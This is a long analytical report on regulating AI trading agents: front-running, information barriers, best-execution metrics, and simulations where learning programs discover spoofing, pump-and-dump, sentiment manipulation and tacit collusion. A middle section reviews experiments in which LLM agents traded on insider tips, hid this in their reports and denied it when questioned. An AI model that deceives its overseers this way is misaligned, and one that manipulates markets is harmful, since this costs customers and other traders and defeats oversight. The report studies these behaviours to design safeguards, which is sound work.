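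A block on new orders also leaves an agent free to cancel existing ones. If the house is already offering shares at $20.02, an agent that learns of a customer's large buy order can cancel the offer and wait for a higher price. Rule 5270 refers to orders that execute, so its text doesn't obviously cover this. Freezing the offer could leave the house unable to respond to unrelated news, so it would be better to have an agent that hasn't seen the customer's order manage the offer.

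### The 50,000-share order

Suppose one agent executes customers' orders and also trades for the house. It leaves this record:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | A customer's order to buy 50,000 shares arrives |
| 10:00:02 | The order enters the agent's context |
| 10:00:05 | The agent buys 5,000 shares for the house at $20.00 |
| 10:00:09 | The agent starts buying for the customer |
| 10:12:00 | The customer's order is complete and the stock trades at $20.10 |

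The house has gained $500 on its 5,000 shares. If its purchase raised the customer's average price by one cent, the customer paid $500 more. The purchase breaches Rule 5270 unless an exception applies, and proving the breach doesn't require showing a gain. The house would still have broken the rule if the price had fallen to $19.90 and left it with a $500 loss.

Rule 5320, by contrast, allows the purchase if the broker immediately gives the customer 5,000 shares at $20.00 or better. The broker may even be able to keep the shares under the large-order exception, because the order is for at least 10,000 shares and its $1 million value exceeds the $100,000 minimum. The exception applies if the broker has disclosed in writing that it may trade alongside such orders, and the customer has had a chance to opt in to the rule's protection but hasn't done so. An agent that checked only Rule 5320 could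 therefore make a purchase that Rule 5270 prohibits. Under the EU rule, an auditor would also have to decide whether the order was likely to have a significant effect on the price, and it is debatable whether a 0.5% rise is significant.

These records would help to settle the matter:

| Record | Evidence for a breach | Evidence against a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's order and earlier messages | The customer revealed the plan before 10:00:05 | The customer first mentioned it afterwards |
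| Log of the agent's context | The order was in the context before the house purchase | It entered only afterwards |
| Tool permissions and shared memory | The agent could look up customer orders | It had no access to them |
| House instructions | No earlier reason to buy | A plan from 9:30 to buy 5,000 shares |
| Consent and use of the shares | No consent, and the house kept the shares | The customer consented and received the shares |
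| Customer's fills | No matching fill at $20.00 or better | An immediate matching fill, which satisfies Rule 5320 only |

The agent's reasoning trace might mention the customer's order, but its absence there would prove little.

The 9:30 plan would help, but an agent often has no written plan. A human trader without one can only insist that they would have bought the shares anyway, but if the trader is a language model, the firm can test this. Shkolnikov (2026) points out in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* that the state of a standard model with fixed parameters depends entirely on the text it has processed so far. The firm could therefore remove the customer's order from the saved context and run the model 100 times. If the model still bought 5,000 shares in 95 of the runs, the order probably had little to do with the purchase. The firm can run this test only if it has kept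 the full context and the same version of the model, which it may not do unless the specification requires it.

### Shared memory and shared models

Using one model for many customers doesn't by itself leak their orders. Two sessions of the same model share its parameters but not their contexts, so a broker can run a customer's agent and a house agent on the same model and still keep their information separate. The separation may even be more complete than between two colleagues who talk to each other. It fails if the developer trains the model on customers' conversations, because information about their orders could then enter the parameters, and the log of a later session's context wouldn't show it. Developers should therefore keep pending orders out of the training data.

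Shared memory is a more immediate problem. Many agents save notes for later sessions, and an agent that executes orders might write that a certain fund plans to buy another 50,000 shares tomorrow. In the morning, the house agent searches the memory for news about the stock and finds the note. The original order had a label, but the note is new text without one. The label therefore has to carry over to everything an agent writes after reading a labeled item, including summaries and messages to other agents. This will restrict many harmless notes because they are hard to identify automatically.

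Telling a model to disregard an order leaves the order in its context, where it can still affect what the model does. People can't forget on command either, which is why firms bar them from trading. With an agent, the firm can also end the session and start another from text that never included the order. In the example above, the new session would have to start from the context as it stood before 10:00:02, since anything the model wrote later may reflect the order.

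In *Artificial Insider*, Manabat doubts that barriers inside a shared system are workable, and argues that a model able to keep some information from some employees would be impractical to use. This objection is serious for an assistant that answers everyone's questions from all of a firm's documents. It is weaker for a trading agent, which needs prices, its own positions and perhaps news, but rarely other customers' orders. The law firm Skadden, in *When AI Models Access Nonpublic Information* (2026), recommends that firms list their restricted data, separate and control AI access to it, and keep audit trails. It also warns that a firm risks scrutiny if its AI tools could foreseeably misuse restricted data, even if nobody trades on it.

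### Experiments with inside information

Because barriers and blocks are costly, a firm might prefer to give an agent the information and tell the agent not to use it. *ReguSim* (2026), a simulation for testing financial compliance, addresses the possibility that an agent will correctly cite a restriction on reselling shares and then sell them anyway. The best-known experiment of this type used a merger tip instead of a customer's order, but in both cases the agent has valuable information that it is not allowed to trade on.

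*Large Language Models Can Strategically Deceive Their Users When Put Under Pressure* (Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn, 2023) describes an experiment in which GPT-4 played an AI investment manager at a fictional firm. Its manager wrote that the company was doing badly. GPT-4 searched for low- and medium-risk trades but found nothing promising, and a colleague predicted a market downturn. Another employee then told it about a coming merger and added that management wouldn't approve of trading on the news. If GPT-4 bought the stock, it had to report the trade to its manager and then say whether it had known about the merger. In some runs, it made the trade, hid the reason and then denied having known. According to Manabat, GPT-4 usually acknowledged in its reasoning that the trade was illegal.

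Shkolnikov objects that the prompt supplied the role and the objective, so the experiment doesn't show that the model had a deceptive goal of its own. Changes to the instructions also had a large effect on how often the model traded. The objection is fair as a point about the model's psychology, but it matters less for a specification. A broker's agent also gets its role and profit target from a prompt, and the customer loses the same amount whether or not the agent has a deceptive goal of its own.

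Later versions of the experiment produced very different rates. In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) gave a 70-billion-parameter Llama model 149 prompts based on the original wording, and the model made the trade in only a minority of its answers. In *When Agents Collude*, Onyame, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test on seven open-weight models from 2024 and early 2025. They varied the pressure on the agent and its instructions, which ranged from ethical to ruthless. They also compared a single agent with a team of three that gathered information, chose a strategy and made the decision. Each rate below comes from 2,800 runs, except the bottom row, which combines 14,000.

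| Condition | Single agent traded on the tip | Team traded on the tip |
|---|---|---|
| High risk of getting caught | 22.1% | 61.5% |
| Low risk of getting caught | 45.4% | 67.5% |
| Existential pressure | 41.5% | 95.6% |
| All five conditions | 35.4% | 68.2% |

Single agents traded about half as often when the prompt described a high risk of getting caught as when it described a low one, even though an agent can't go to prison. For teams the difference was small. Part of the gap between teams and single agents may come from how Onyame and colleagues divided the work. The first agent's job included passing on relevant private market signals as well as public ones, so the tip reached the others as a normal part of the process. No prompt told any agent to trade on it. A firm could easily build such a team by accident if it told one agent to gather everything relevant.

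Asking the agents afterwards rarely revealed that they had used the tip. About nine in ten reports on insider trades concealed it, for both single agents and teams, and nearly all of those agents continued to hide it under direct questioning. Even with ethical instructions, single agents traded, concealed the tip and then denied it in 7% of runs, and teams did so in 37%, compared with 60% and 83% under ruthless instructions. Training on general examples of honesty reduced the overall rate of insider trades to 24% for single agents and 37% for teams.

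The evidence on newer models is less direct. Shkolnikov tested two open-weight models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6, but wrote the insider trade into the script and measured only their preference for concealing the tip. This preference was stronger when the manager didn't already know about the tip, by 33 percentage points for Gemma and 13 for Qwen, though the size of the effect depended heavily on how the question was worded. *AgentDecept* (2026), a broader benchmark of deception under pressure, found few cases for GPT-6 Astra, none among the clear results for Claude Opus 5, and the highest rate for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

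A broker that lets customers choose among several models can't assume that every model handles restricted information equally well. Testing each model on pending customer orders, as well as on merger tips, would show how much damage could result if an information barrier failed. Good test results wouldn't justify removing the barrier, because an agent that never receives an order can't trade on it, whichever model the customer picks.

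## Turning best-execution duties into a measurable objective

A broker can obey every front-running rule and still fill a customer's order slowly, at a poor price or not at all. Best-execution law covers these failures. It requires a careful process, and regulators judge the results over many orders, so a specification based on it is more like a score for the agent to improve than a list of forbidden acts. The law names the factors in the score but mostly doesn't set their weights. The developer has to choose them, and a bad choice can teach the agent to serve its customers badly.

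### The duty in the US and the EU

FINRA's *5310. Best Execution and Interpositioning* requires brokers to use "reasonable diligence" to find the best market for a security and trade there, so that the customer's price is as favorable as possible under prevailing conditions. The rule lists five factors for judging diligence: the character of the market (such as its volatility and liquidity), the size and type of the transaction, the number of markets checked, the accessibility of the quotation, and the terms of the order. Brokers must also make every effort to fully and promptly execute marketable orders, which are orders that can trade immediately at current prices.

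A broker that doesn't review each order must conduct a "regular and rigorous" review at least every quarter, for each security and type of order. It must compare its executions with those it could have obtained from competing markets, then change its routing or justify keeping it. The comparison covers prices relative to the best quotes, how often limit orders fill, speed, size, transaction costs and the customer's needs.

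Article 27 of MiFID II, the EU directive that governs investment firms, requires firms to take "all sufficient steps" to obtain the best possible result, considering price, costs, speed, likelihood of execution and settlement, size, nature and anything else relevant, according to the text in *Authorisation and Operating Conditions for Investment Firms*. The previous directive required only "reasonable" steps, and ESMA, the EU's markets supervisor, regards "sufficient" as a higher bar. ESMA explains that for retail clients, firms must judge the result by total consideration, which combines the price with the costs of execution. This is the closest either regime comes to fixing the weights of these factors. The UK's FCA has kept the "all sufficient steps" wording.

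### Recent changes

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees FINRA, proposed its own best-execution rule in 2023. The rule would have required all brokers to have detailed policies and procedures, according to LexBlog's *SEC Formally Withdraws Various Proposed Rules* (2025). The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025 and said in *Regulation Best Execution* (2025) that it did not intend to issue a final version. FINRA's rule therefore remains the main standard, although the SEC also interprets the antifraud laws as requiring best execution.

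The SEC's June 2026 proposal to rescind Rule 611, *The Trade-Through Rule and Locked and Crossed Markets Provisions of Regulation NMS* (2026), could matter more. Since 2005, the rule has required exchanges and other trading centers to prevent trade-throughs, which are trades at a worse price than the best one displayed on another exchange. Jones Day's *From Rigid Routing to Best Execution* (2026) explains that Rule 5310 would become the governing framework if Rule 611 were rescinded. Lyudvig's *SEC Eyes Sweeping Market Reforms* (2026) reports that the changes could come in early 2027. A program can detect most trade-throughs from one trade and the quotes at that moment, so the rescission would remove the part of the US regime that is easiest to check.

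FINRA responded in *Regulatory Notice 26-15* (2026) by asking for comments on its guidance, but it proposed no change to Rule 5310. The industry group SIFMA wants the SEC and FINRA to publish a new best-execution framework well before Rule 611 ends.

The EU has moved away from public statistics on execution quality. MiFID II originally required both trading venues and investment firms to publish them periodically, as Financial Institutions News' *ESMA publishes final report on investment firm best execution reporting* (2022) describes. The European Commission proposed abolishing the venues' reports, and a 2024 revision of the directive ended both requirements. In April 2025, ESMA (2025) published draft standards on how firms should choose venues, write their execution policies and check whether the policies work. A&O Shearman's *ESMA final report on order execution policy technical standards*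 (2025) traces these standards to a finding that firms had documented and demonstrated best execution poorly. An auditor of an EU trading agent will therefore have fewer public figures for comparison and depend more on the firm's own records.

### Why one order proves little

A single episode can prove spoofing, but a single bad fill rarely proves a breach of best execution, because the price may have moved just after the broker checked the right markets. Good fills don't prove compliance either, since FINRA considers it a violation for a broker to send all its orders to another broker without independently reviewing the results, even if its customers got good prices.

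Chance can hide the difference between a good agent and a mediocre one. Suppose random price movements while an agent works an order have a standard deviation of 100 basis points (1%). If the orders are independent, the average cost over 100 orders has a standard error of 10 basis points. It takes 10,000 orders to reduce that to 1 basis point. An auditor couldn't detect a difference of 3 basis points between two agents from one customer's trades, but a broker with thousands of customers could. Orders that fill immediately are easier to compare because the price has less time to move.

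Customers also want different things. A retail customer usually expects a full and prompt fill, while a fund buying 200,000 shares may accept hours of delay to avoid revealing its plans. FINRA counts the customer's expectations as part of diligence, so a delay that serves the fund well can be bad service for a retail customer.

### Implementation shortfall

One way to combine several of the legal factors is to convert them into money. Implementation shortfall, a measure that André Perold of Harvard Business School introduced in 1988, compares the actual trades with an ideal in which the whole order fills immediately at the price at the time of the decision. For a purchase:

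*shortfall = shares filled × (average fill price − decision price) + shares unfilled × (final price − decision price) + fees*

Suppose a customer decides to buy 10,000 shares at $50.00, a $500,000 order. The agent buys 8,000 at an average of $50.04. The other 2,000 stay unfilled, and the price ends at $50.20. The filled shares cost 8,000 × $0.04 = $320 more than planned, and the customer misses a gain of 2,000 × $0.20 = $400 on the rest. Ignoring fees, the shortfall is $720, or 14.4 basis points of $500,000.

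If the score ignores the unfilled shares, only the $320 remains. That is 6.4 basis points of the full order, or 8 basis points of the $400,000 that the 8,000 shares would have cost at the decision price. The omission can also reverse the ranking of agents. This table compares the agent above with two others in the same market:

| Agent | Shares bought | Average price | Full shortfall | Score on filled shares only |
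|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buys at once | 10,000 | $50.06 | $600 (12 basis points) | 12 basis points |
| Waits for better prices | 8,000 | $50.04 | $720 (14.4 basis points) | 8 basis points |
| Never pays more than $50.00 | 1,000 | $50.00 | $1,800 (36 basis points) | 0 basis points |

The agent with a perfect score on filled shares served the customer worst. Training on that score would teach an agent to stop buying whenever the price rises, which is when the customer most wanted the shares. But the full measure, which also counts unfilled shares, is fair only on average, because on a day when the price fell to $49.80, the 2,000 unfilled shares would have saved the customer $400 and turned the $720 shortfall into an $80 gain.

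Implementation shortfall covers price, costs, speed and the likelihood of execution, but not harm to other traders. The false 40-lot order in the spoofing example lowered the cost of a purchase by $2, so the same trick would reduce an agent's shortfall. A developer therefore has to combine shortfall with conduct rules that the agent may not break, as in constrained reinforcement learning. Automatic checks that enforce such rules can also increase shortfall. Sweckard (2026), a retail investor, complained to FINRA that brokers' price limits change orders to prices at which the orders can't execute.

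### Benchmarks an agent can beat too easily

Brokers often compare the prices they get on small orders with the national best bid and offer (NBBO), the best prices displayed across US exchanges. The NBBO leaves out odd lots, which for most stocks are orders of fewer than 100 shares. Suppose the NBBO offer is $50.03 while another trader displays 40 shares at $50.00. A broker that fills a 40-share buy order at $50.02 can report a cent per share of price improvement, even though the customer paid two cents per share more than the displayed odd-lot price. Angel (2026) proposed to FINRA that brokers use the best displayed price for the order's size, including odd lots, as the benchmark.

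For larger orders, FINRA asked about alternatives such as the volume-weighted average price, which is the average price of all trades in a period, with larger trades counting more. An agent that accounts for most of the volume largely sets this benchmark. Suppose it buys 10,000 shares, pushes the price up and pays $50.20 on average, while everyone else trades 2,500 shares at $50.25. The benchmark is then $50.21, so the agent has beaten it by a cent. But if the decision price was $50.00, the customer has paid $2,000 more than planned.

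Even implementation shortfall depends on when measurement starts. Suppose a customer asks for shares at 10:00, when they cost $50.00, and the agent studies the news until 10:30, when they cost $50.15. If the agent records 10:30 as the time of the decision, the score omits the 15-cent rise. For a direct instruction to buy, measurement should start when the instruction arrives. For a standing instruction such as "buy after a 2% fall", it should start when the condition is met. Open-ended requests to build a portfolio have no obvious starting point, so the agent should make a timestamped record of the stock and size it has chosen before it starts trading.

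FINRA also asked whether it should create safe harbors, perhaps including one for large orders that meet a specified benchmark. Developers would welcome a clear target, but an agent trained to meet the benchmark might learn to influence it. A safe harbor for agents would therefore also need to limit their share of the trading that determines the benchmark.

### Routing that pays the broker

An agent can also serve its customers badly because the broker's income depends on where their orders go. The Information reported that Robinhood charges no commission on stock trades and instead earns money from payment for order flow, the fees market makers and exchanges pay it for customers' orders. Market makers base these payments on how much they expect to earn from the orders.

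Suppose the best offer is $20.03 and a broker can send a 100-share purchase to one of two market makers. The first fills it at $20.028 and pays the broker 0.2 cents a share. The second fills it at $20.026 and pays the broker nothing. If the broker chooses the first, the customer pays 20 cents more and the broker earns 20 cents. Over a million such orders, $200,000 moves from customers to the broker. Both prices beat the NBBO, so every order would pass a test against that benchmark.

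FINRA holds that these payments may not interfere with best execution and that brokers may not count them when assessing the quality of a market. Brokers must still consider in their quarterly review whether such arrangements exist, presumably because the arrangements could explain a poor routing decision. The EU has banned these payments on retail orders, and the transitional exemption for some member states ended on June 30, 2026.

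Excluding the broker's revenue from a routing agent's objective is an obvious precaution, but it isn't enough if the broker lets the agent choose only among venues that pay the broker. The agent could then always pick the best available venue and still miss better execution elsewhere, and its routing logs would show no bias. This is a good reason for FINRA's requirement that reviews include markets to which the broker doesn't currently send orders.

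Best-execution rules don't cover every conflict of this kind. The Information noted that payments may be lower for very liquid stocks, where there is less room to profit. A broker that hosts its own agents would therefore earn more if they traded more often or preferred less liquid stocks, even if every order got an excellent price. A developer could check for this by comparing an agent's stock choices and trading frequency with those of a version whose instructions and training leave out the broker's revenue.

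### Written reasons and periodic comparisons

FINRA's examiners have found brokers that never compared their results with competing markets, neglected some types of order or used routing logic that wasn't based on execution quality, according to FINRA's *Customer Order Handling*. FINRA also advises brokers to be ready to explain their analysis and show evidence for it. For a trading agent, that evidence would include these records for each order:

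| Record | Use in an audit |
|---|---|
| The customer's instruction, with its time and the price at that moment | Fixes the start of the shortfall |
| Quotes on every accessible venue when the agent chose a route | Shows what else was available |
| The chosen venue and the reason, written before the result | Allows a check of the reason against the quotes |
| Fills, fees and any payment to the broker | Separates the customer's cost from the broker's income |
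| Unfilled shares and the price at a fixed later time | Keeps abandoned orders in the score |

The reason given for a route should cite figures an auditor can check, such as "Sent to this exchange because it displayed 300 shares at $50.03 and filled 94% of similar orders last month." "Sent for best execution" is useless because it contains no such figures. A language model can write a plausible explanation for almost any route, so a separate program should compare the explanation with the stored data.

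The quarterly comparison is difficult because the broker knows only what happened on the venue it used for each order. If it sends difficult orders to one exchange and easy ones to a market maker, the exchange will look worse even if it would have done better with the same orders. The broker could avoid this by sending a small random share of similar orders to competing venues, as long as it has no reason to expect worse prices there. It should then calculate the shortfall for each venue, including orders that the agent canceled or never completed.

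An agent shouldn't be the only check on its own routing. FINRA asked whether an order router with built-in best-execution logic could count as an order-by-order review. Sidley's *"FINRA Forward" Turns its Focus to Best Execution* (2026) calls accepting this a potentially significant shift for brokers that fill customers' orders from their own inventory, since FINRA's guidance requires them to analyze each of those orders. If the same model chose the route and approved it, an error in its assessment of a venue would affect both steps.

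### When the customer brings the agent

Rule 5310, like FINRA's front-running rules, doesn't bind an outside agent that a customer connects. Robinhood tells customers who use such an agent that all investment decisions are theirs.

This division can leave most of the shortfall outside anyone's best-execution duty. Suppose the customer's own agent handled the 10,000-share purchase by sending many small market orders over an hour, and stopped after 8,000 shares. The best offer averaged $50.045 when the orders arrived, and the broker filled them at an average of $50.04, saving the customer half a cent a share, or $40. The agent's timing and its failure to finish cost $760, so the total shortfall is still $720 after the broker's saving. The broker's record is excellent, and the broker may never have known that the customer wanted 10,000 shares.

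The broker owes even less if the agent specifies the route. Under Rule 5310, a broker that receives an unsolicited instruction to use a particular market doesn't have to look for a better one. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/565* (2017) similarly treats a firm as meeting its duty to the extent that it follows the client's specific instructions. An agent that routinely named a venue could therefore give up part of its customer's protection without the customer noticing. Its specification should forbid naming a venue the customer hasn't asked for.

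A broker that hosts the agent probably owes more, because its own system chooses when to trade. US brokers distinguish held orders, which they must try to execute immediately, from not-held orders, where the customer gives them discretion over time and price. They must still use that discretion to seek the best fill under the agreed terms and market conditions. An agent that decides when to buy exercises much the same discretion, so the cost of its delays arguably falls within the duty. But FINRA is already concerned about account agreements that label all of a retail customer's orders as not held when the customer expects immediate execution. A broker could use such a label to excuse delays caused by a slow agent rather than by a decision to wait.

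EU law covers more of the firms involved in a trade. Under *Operating Conditions for Investment Firms*, firms that manage portfolios or pass clients' orders to others must also take all sufficient steps to obtain the best result. An investment firm whose agent chose trades for clients would have this duty even if another firm executed the trades, but a software company that isn't an investment firm would not.

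In June 2026, seven members of the U.S. House of Representatives asked the SEC whether a customer's use of an outside agent changes the broker's obligations, including best execution (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). FINRA's rule that a broker can't transfer its duty suggests that the broker still owes full diligence in handling each order it receives. That duty doesn't cover the half hour the agent spent deciding before it sent the order. A customer who wants that delay measured needs an agent whose own specification counts both the delay and the shares the agent failed to buy.

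## Trading programs that learn to manipulate from profit alone

Training an agent to maximize profit or minimize shortfall rewards it for placing false orders whenever they move the price in its favor. In several simulated markets, programs given only a financial goal learned spoofing or other kinds of manipulation through reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and shifts toward the actions that earned more. Most of these programs were not trained on language or law, so the results apply directly to trading systems trained on profit but only partly to language models prompted to trade.

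### How a false order earns credit

The experiments mostly use Q-learning or methods built on it. The program keeps an estimate of the long-run reward for each action in each situation, and updates it after every step:

*new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (reward + γ × best estimate in the next situation)*

Here α sets how fast the program learns, and γ discounts later rewards. The last term passes credit back from the action that earns money to the actions before it.

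Suppose a program owns some shares and places a large bid just below the best price, which costs $1 in fees. Other traders see the demand and raise their own bids. The program then sells its shares for a gain of $100 and cancels the large bid. All estimates start at zero, the learning rate α is 0.5 and the discount factor γ is 1. After the first round, the estimate for placing the bid is −$0.50, because its update includes only the fee, and the estimate for selling is $50. In the second round, the update for the bid also includes the $50 estimate for selling, so the bid's estimate rises to $24.25. Over many rounds it approaches $99, even though placing the bid earns nothing directly.

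If other traders respond to the orders the program displays and it profits from their response, it will repeat whatever it did beforehand, even if it has no model of why the price rose.

*Learning Unfair Trading* (Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard, 2015) presents an early model that applied reinforcement learning to spoofing. The program was given manipulative actions and learned only when to use them. The later experiments are more worrying because their programs have only ordinary actions to choose from.

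### Byrd's spoofing agent

The clearest demonstration is *Learning Not to Spoof* (Byrd, 2022). Its simulated market has 1,000 traders that ignore the order book and trade on their own valuations, plus 10 fast traders that predict short-term price moves from the balance of waiting orders. The learning agent can buy immediately, bid slightly below the current price, sell its shares, cancel its orders, refresh its bids or do nothing. Its inputs are only a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether it holds shares, whether it has open orders and whether selling now would reach its profit target. Its reward is the gain or loss when it closes a position, minus a small charge for each request it sends to the exchange.

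Byrd trained the agent for 10 simulated market days, tested it on 10 more and compared it with simpler traders. A separate program, the recognizer, scored each trader's actions from 0 to 1 for how closely they resembled spoofing.

| Trader | Average daily profit | Average spoofing score |
|---|---|---|
| Honest strategy written by hand | $517 | 0.000 |
| Learner that can only buy, sell at once or wait | $405 | 0.000 |
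| Spoofing strategy written by hand | $48,627 | 0.842 |
| Learner with the full set of actions | $23,644 to $120,997, depending on the size of its bids | 0.755 |

The money came from the fast traders, the only ones who read the order book. With bids of 1,500 shares, the size at which the learner did best, the ten fast traders lost a total of about $5 million a day. The learner gained only about 2% of that. Because gains and losses in the simulation nearly cancel out, almost all the rest went to the traders who ignored the book. If real markets were anything like this, a penalty based on the agent's profit would badly understate the harm.

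The learner also had rare but very large losses, which Byrd suspects came from false bids that accidentally filled.

The profits alone don't prove that the learner was spoofing, because the restricted learner couldn't place limit orders at all and might have earned more with honest ones. The case therefore rests on the recognizer. Byrd trained it to tell a hand-written spoofer from the other simulated traders, none of which was a market maker. It looks at 20 actions in a row, and for each one it sees only whether the action was an order or a cancellation and whether it concerned buying or selling. A score of 0.755 is good evidence that the learner acted like the hand-written spoofer, but the recognizer might give an honest market maker a high score too. (Byrd also used it as a penalty during training.)

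The dollar amounts mean little outside the simulation. The fast traders follow a fixed rule, so they keep relying on the order book even when each is losing hundreds of thousands of dollars a day. Real firms would change their programs or stop trading.

### When manipulation is the best strategy

In *Spoofing and Manipulating Order Books with Learning Algorithms*, Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas (2024) work out which market conditions lead a learning program to manipulate. For their main result, they calculate the best strategy in a model of the order book and assume that a competent learning algorithm will find it, so the result doesn't depend on training a particular program.

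The model's market maker knows its inventory and the tilt of the book, which depends on the volumes waiting at the best bid and the best offer:

*imbalance = (bid volume − offer volume) ÷ (bid volume + offer volume)*

The book is buy-heavy when the imbalance is above 1/3, sell-heavy when it is below −1/3 and neutral in between. With 400 shares bid and 100 offered, the imbalance is 0.6, so the book is buy-heavy. In each period the market maker can place a small or a large limit order on either side, send a market order or do nothing. Limit orders that don't fill expire before the next period. The reward is the change in wealth, minus a penalty that grows with the square of the inventory.

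These actions are manipulative only when combined in sequence. A market maker with too many shares places a large *buy* order, which tilts the order book toward buyers, and then offers shares for sale in the next period.

*Information-based models in centralised and decentralised exchanges* (García Arenas, 2025), a thesis that develops the same model, includes Nasdaq data from April 2023 that show why this can be profitable. For Cisco, a sell order at the best price had a 0.93% chance of filling within a second when the book was sell-heavy and a 3.84% chance when it was buy-heavy. Suppose the book is sell-heavy and the market maker wants to sell. An honest offer that waits for two seconds has about a 1.9% chance of filling if the book doesn't change. If the market maker instead uses the first second to place a large bid that makes the book buy-heavy, then offers its shares during the next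 second, the chance is 3.84%. However, there is a 4% risk that someone sells to the large bid first, which would leave the market maker with even more shares.

Manipulation is the best strategy for some range of inventory penalties if these probabilities meet three main conditions. Offers must fill more easily than bids in a buy-heavy book, and bids more easily than offers in a sell-heavy one. The effect must be about equally strong on both sides, and a large order must be likely to tilt the book. García Arenas found such a range of penalties for every stock tested, including Apple, Microsoft and Tesla.

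A market maker with a low inventory penalty tolerates large inventories and manipulates more often, while one with a high enough penalty never manipulates. The developer chooses this penalty, so it should be possible to estimate before deployment whether the chosen value would lead to manipulation. Manipulation also disappears as the gap between the best bid and the best offer shrinks to zero, because the market maker can then sell at once without accepting a worse price.

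In part of the range, the market maker is better off if its large order fills, because it can then quickly resell the share at a profit. García Arenas counts the sequence as spoofing only when a fill would leave the market maker worse off. As with the 40-lot order, the order record can't distinguish the two cases, but the program's estimates of future reward can, and a firm can save those estimates.

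The weakest part of the argument is the step from the data to the model. The data show traders behave differently when the order book is tilted, but most of those tilts presumably came from genuine orders. The model assumes that a false order gets the same response, and that this response doesn't fade with repetition. If a large bid vanished every few seconds, other traders would probably learn to ignore it.

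### Manipulation with genuine trades

A program can also manipulate a price without placing orders meant to be cancelled. *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo, 2026) studies a market in which every trade moves the price, but the move grows much more slowly than the size of the trade. An order ten times as large moves the price only about 1.26 times as far.

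Suppose each purchase of one share raises the price by a cent. A program that buys ten shares one at a time pays an average of 4.5 cents per share above the starting price. It can then sell all ten at 10 cents per share above the starting price, less the extra cost of selling so many at once. This is a pump-and-dump scheme, in which a trader drives up the price of something it owns and then sells.

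Tsaknaki and colleagues trained an agent in this market for 500 rounds of 21 steps each, and it had to finish each round with no shares. It learned to buy for 20 steps and sell everything in the last one. When prices were fairly calm, this produced a small but statistically significant profit. At the volatility they estimated from Microsoft's shares, which was more than five times as high, the profit was indistinguishable from zero over 1,000 test runs. The same was true of strategies computed with full knowledge of how the market worked, so the manipulation was hard to exploit at this level of noise.

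It's doubtful how much of this the agent discovered by itself. Tsaknaki and colleagues note that it bought first because of how they defined the reward for each step, and that flipping a sign in that definition made it sell first. An agent that simply kept trading in one direction would produce the same pattern, because the rules forced it to reverse at the end. Byrd's agent had no such constraint, so it is better evidence that learners find manipulation by themselves.

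### Posts that move the price

Other traders respond to more than displayed orders. Byrd (2025), in *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents*, gave a trading agent access to a simulated social media feed. About every 30 seconds, the agent output a quantity to buy or sell and a sentiment between −1 (extremely negative) and 1 (extremely positive). A small language model, Llama 3.2, turned the sentiment into a post about the stock. Another trader sampled the feed about once a minute, classified the posts as positive, neutral or negative, and traded in the direction of the strongest sentiment.

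The agent's reward was the percentage change in the value of its portfolio, and it had no information about what the second number did. Byrd replayed real Nasdaq orders for eight stocks and one fund, running 180 trials with the agent's posts and 180 without. With the posts, the agent made an average profit of about $803 per session, 50% more than the $533 it made without them, and the other trader's losses were 14% larger. Byrd concludes that the agent learned to use its posts to push the other trader in a direction that was profitable for the agent.

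This evidence is weaker than the 50% figure makes it seem. Profits varied widely between trials, with standard deviations of around $2,000 for most of the stocks, and Byrd reports no significance test. If the trials were independent and evenly divided among the nine securities, the difference would be only about 1.4 standard errors, which could easily be chance. Profit also fell for two of the nine. Byrd tested the agent on the same hour of data it had trained on, and the trader reading the posts followed a fixed rule, so it couldn't learn to distrust them. The experiment is more useful as an example of a problem that can't be detected from order records.

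Suppose such an agent leaves this record:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | Buys 500 shares at $223.50 |
| 10:00:30 | Publishes an enthusiastic post about the company |
| 10:01:10 | Another trader reads the post and buys, and the price rises |
| 10:02:00 | Sells 500 shares at $223.60 |

The agent made $50. It placed both orders to be filled, and both were. Because it canceled nothing, order-pattern tests for spoofing can't flag it, and it had no customer orders to trade ahead of. The post may contain only opinions, and many honest investors praise stocks they own. The manipulation is in how the post and the sale are connected, which an auditor can see only by combining the order record with a record of everything the agent published.

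Neither part of the system contained the whole scheme. The trading policy chose the tone of the post but couldn't read it. The language model wrote the post in that tone but didn't control the trades. An auditor who searched the language model's text for a scheme would probably find nothing.

The EU's definition of manipulation is broad enough to cover this case, but a specification that only sets conditions on orders would miss it. A simple addition would forbid an agent from publishing anything about a security it holds or may soon trade. That is stricter than the law, but most trading agents have no need to post about stocks. Checking the posts for false statements would also catch some cases, such as one of Byrd's runs in which the language model described a sale of 10,000 shares that never happened.

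### Collusion without an agreement

Several learning programs can do harm together even if each one's trades look harmless. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulated speculators who repeatedly receive private information about an asset's value. Each speculator earns more if they all hold back from trading heavily on that information, because heavy trading moves the price close to the true value before they can earn much. Q-learning programs acting as the speculators learned to hold back without communicating.

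The programs held back from aggressive trading in two ways, depending on the market. When prices clearly reflected what the programs had done, they traded cautiously after a moderate price move and aggressively after a large one. If one program traded aggressively enough to cause a large move, the others did the same, and all of them earned less for a time. When prices were noisy, the programs held back because of a learning error. After some bad luck with aggressive trading, a program lowered its estimate of how profitable that strategy was and stopped using it, so it never learned that the estimate was too low. Dou and colleagues call this second route "artificial stupidity".

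Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion means a secret agreement, and that the Wharton paper itself says there was none. That is a fair objection to the word, but the speculators still earned more than they would have under competition, and prices still carried less information. None of the rules on spoofing, front-running or best execution requires a speculator to trade more aggressively, so a specification drawn from them would not cover what these programs did. An auditor would need to estimate what the group would have earned under competition, which requires a model of the whole market.

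When two programs learn together, one can also do most of the manipulating. Cartea and colleagues let two market makers learn side by side in a model based on Amazon's stock. When both started with the same surplus of shares and acted every half second, one averaged 15.2 manipulative sequences over 50 periods and the other only 1.2. The second apparently benefited from the tilts the first created, but an audit of the second alone would have found very little manipulation.

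### Learning to evade a detector

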